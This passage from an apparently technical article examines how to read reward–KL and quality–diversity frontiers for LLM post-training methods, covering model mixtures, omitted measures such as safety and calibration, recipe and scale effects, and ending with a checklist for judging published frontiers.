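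Mixing two models, by choosing one at random for each answer, can improve on a model that lies between them on a reward–KL curve. Suppose a method produces models with reward gains of 3 at 2 nats, 3.5 at 5 nats and 6 at 8 nats. Neither of the other models dominates the middle one, but an equal mixture of them does, because it has an average gain of 4.5 at no more than 5 nats. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) gives the general result that, when policies may be random, the policies that are best for some weighted sum of the objectives are enough to construct the whole frontier. This result applies to averages, so half the users of an equal mixture still get an answer from the lower-reward model.

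Pairwise diversity, the chance that two random answers to a prompt differ, behaves differently. For a mixture it is

$$D = \lambda^2 D_1 + (1-\lambda)^2 D_2 + 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\,D_{12}$$

where D₁₂ is the chance that an answer from one model differs from an answer from the other. Two models that each repeat a single answer have a diversity of 0 apart. If their answers differ, an equal mixture has a diversity of 0.5. The random choice has to happen afresh for each answer, since assigning each prompt permanently to one model would leave the diversity at 0. By this measure and by cosine distance, a mixture is never less diverse than the straight line between its two models would suggest.

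A diversity of 0.5 may still be of little use, because this mixture can only give two answers. But the mixture is a useful baseline. If a new method is no more diverse than a mixture of two ordinary models with the same average reward, its extra training has gained nothing over the mixture in reward or diversity.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes using mixtures deliberately. The method learns a small set of reward functions so that the share of functions that score one answer above another matches the share of human raters who prefer that answer. A developer would train one model on each reward function and pick a model at random for each request. In the paper's experiments, these sets matched raters better than any single reward function could, but this doesn't establish how varied or good the resulting models' answers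 would be.

### Measures missing from the plot

A dominated model may be the best one on a measure that the plot leaves out. In the comparison by Janiak and colleagues, ORPO dominated DPO on factuality and diversity for familiar prompts at a temperature of 1, though the difference in diversity was small. Adding safety reverses the recommendation for anyone who expects harmful requests:

| Test set | Harmful requests answered by ORPO | Harmful requests answered by DPO |
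|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 41.6% | 11.0% |
| DataAdvisor | 45.8% | 2.4% |

DPO didn't achieve this by refusing everything, since it refused at most 2.2% of harmless prompts in any test set.

Calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, can also suffer without the frontier showing it. A common way to detect an unreliable answer is to ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Liu points out that this can't work when a model always gives the same answer, right or wrong. On those questions the method did exactly as well as chance. The model's uncertainty about individual tokens did slightly better. It was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

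Cost at generation time is another common omission, and it matters most for best-of-N.

If every measure went into one test of dominance, few models would be dominated. If ten models' scores on different measures were unrelated, about three models would be on the frontier with two measures, five with three measures, and eight with five measures. It is usually better to set limits first, such as a maximum rate of harmful answers and a maximum cost, and then plot only the models that meet them.

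### Recipes and algorithms

Each point on a frontier comes from a whole recipe, which includes the reference model, the data, the tuning and the software as well as the algorithm. Changing another part of the recipe can change how the algorithms rank. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to summarise Reddit posts and measured the semantic diversity of its summaries of news articles. It repeated this with several ways of adapting the model to news:

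| Adaptation | SFT | PPO | GRPO | DPO | KTO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Reddit only) | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Fine-tuning on news | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Fine-tuning on both | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Pseudolabelling (training on model-written summaries) | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

PPO is the least diverse method in the top row and the second most diverse in the bottom row. After fine-tuning on news, the choice of algorithm makes almost no difference to diversity. Researchers who tested only one of these rows could have reported that PPO reduces diversity, that it preserves it, or that the choice of algorithm has no effect, depending on the row.

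Which training stage reduces diversity also seems to depend on the recipe. Fortier and colleagues found that answers from Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 were already very similar after SFT, and DPO added only a little. In the Zephyr models, Liu found that SFT raised the share of single-group questions from 0% to 1.5% and DPO raised it to 4%. The two studies measured similarity differently, which may explain part of the disagreement, but the Olmo 3 results described earlier also suggest that training data matters a lot.

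Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with ordinary DPO and 19 variants of it, using five seeds each and keeping the rest of the recipe fixed, including the code and data. No variant was significantly more accurate than ordinary DPO on GSM8K. Only SimPO, which drops the reference model and adjusts for answer length, differed significantly, scoring 11.5 points lower.

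This is a good reason to doubt small reported gains from new loss functions, but it doesn't show that the variants are equal. With the typical scatter between seeds, a variant would have needed a lead of about six points to pass the corrected test, so the paper is wrong to claim that it could reliably detect a one-point difference. For 12 of the 20 methods, a software fault also stopped the seed from changing the order of the data, so all five seeds ended with exactly the same training loss.

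To test whether a difference comes from the algorithm, researchers can train both algorithms on each of two datasets, with equal tuning. If the same algorithm leads on both datasets, the data is a less likely explanation. If a different algorithm leads on each, the result depends on the combination of algorithm and dataset.

### From small models to larger ones

Most of the experiments described so far used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the evidence that their rankings hold for larger models is weak. Li found a reversal even within that range. These are accuracies on GSM8K:

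| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% |

Much of the reversal comes from formatting, because the test counts an answer only if it appears in a set format. Under a looser rule for finding the answer, the 7-billion-parameter models score about 80.3% with SFT and 80.9% with SimPO, so SimPO's lead almost disappears. Even so, SimPO went from 16 points behind SFT on the small model to level with it at 7 billion parameters, so testing only the small model would have been misleading. The larger models also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. LoRA made no clear difference at 3 billion parameters, but Li didn't test full training at 7 billion. The study covered one model family and didn't measure diversity.

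The evidence on diversity itself extends to larger models but doesn't compare algorithms. Springer and colleagues found, in models of up to 72 billion parameters, that base models gain story diversity with size while post-trained models lose it. Experiments on small models may therefore understate how much variety post-training removes from large ones. Asking for several different stories at once narrowed the gap between base and post-trained models but didn't close it.

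The decline isn't always steady. Zhang and colleagues counted 5.66 distinct answers out of ten for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, 3.25 at 9 billion and 3.03 at 27 billion. The result also depends on the measure. When Shypula and colleagues took quality into account, they found that larger models produced somewhat more distinct answers.

The early convergence that Fortier and colleagues found after SFT seems to carry over from small models to large ones, since it appeared in models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and also in models of 32 and 70 billion. This result concerns stages of training, so it doesn't show whether DPO and PPO would rank the same way in larger models. A developer working with a large model can use a small-model frontier to choose a shortlist of methods, then train those at full size with a few settings each.

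### A checklist for a published frontier

1. **Quality:** Did the score come from something other than the reward used in training?
2. **Drift or diversity:** Is KL measured from the same model for every method? Do the diversity measures cover meaning as well as wording?
3. **Sampling:** Do both coordinates of each point use the same temperature, and does a quality–diversity plot include a temperature sweep?
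4. **Effort:** How many settings did each method get, and did the authors retest the winners on new prompts and new training seeds?
5. **Curves:** Can you see the individual points and their uncertainty, and does the lead hold across the range that the methods share?
6. **Baselines:** Does the new method beat an ordinary model at a higher temperature, best-of-N and a simple mixture of two models?
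7. **Prompts:** Are there results for each type of task, and how often does each model give only one distinct answer?
8. **Missing measures:** Would safety, factual accuracy, calibration or running cost change the choice?
9. **Cause:** What differs between the recipes besides the algorithm?
10. **Size:** Has anyone repeated the comparison on a model close to the size you plan to use?
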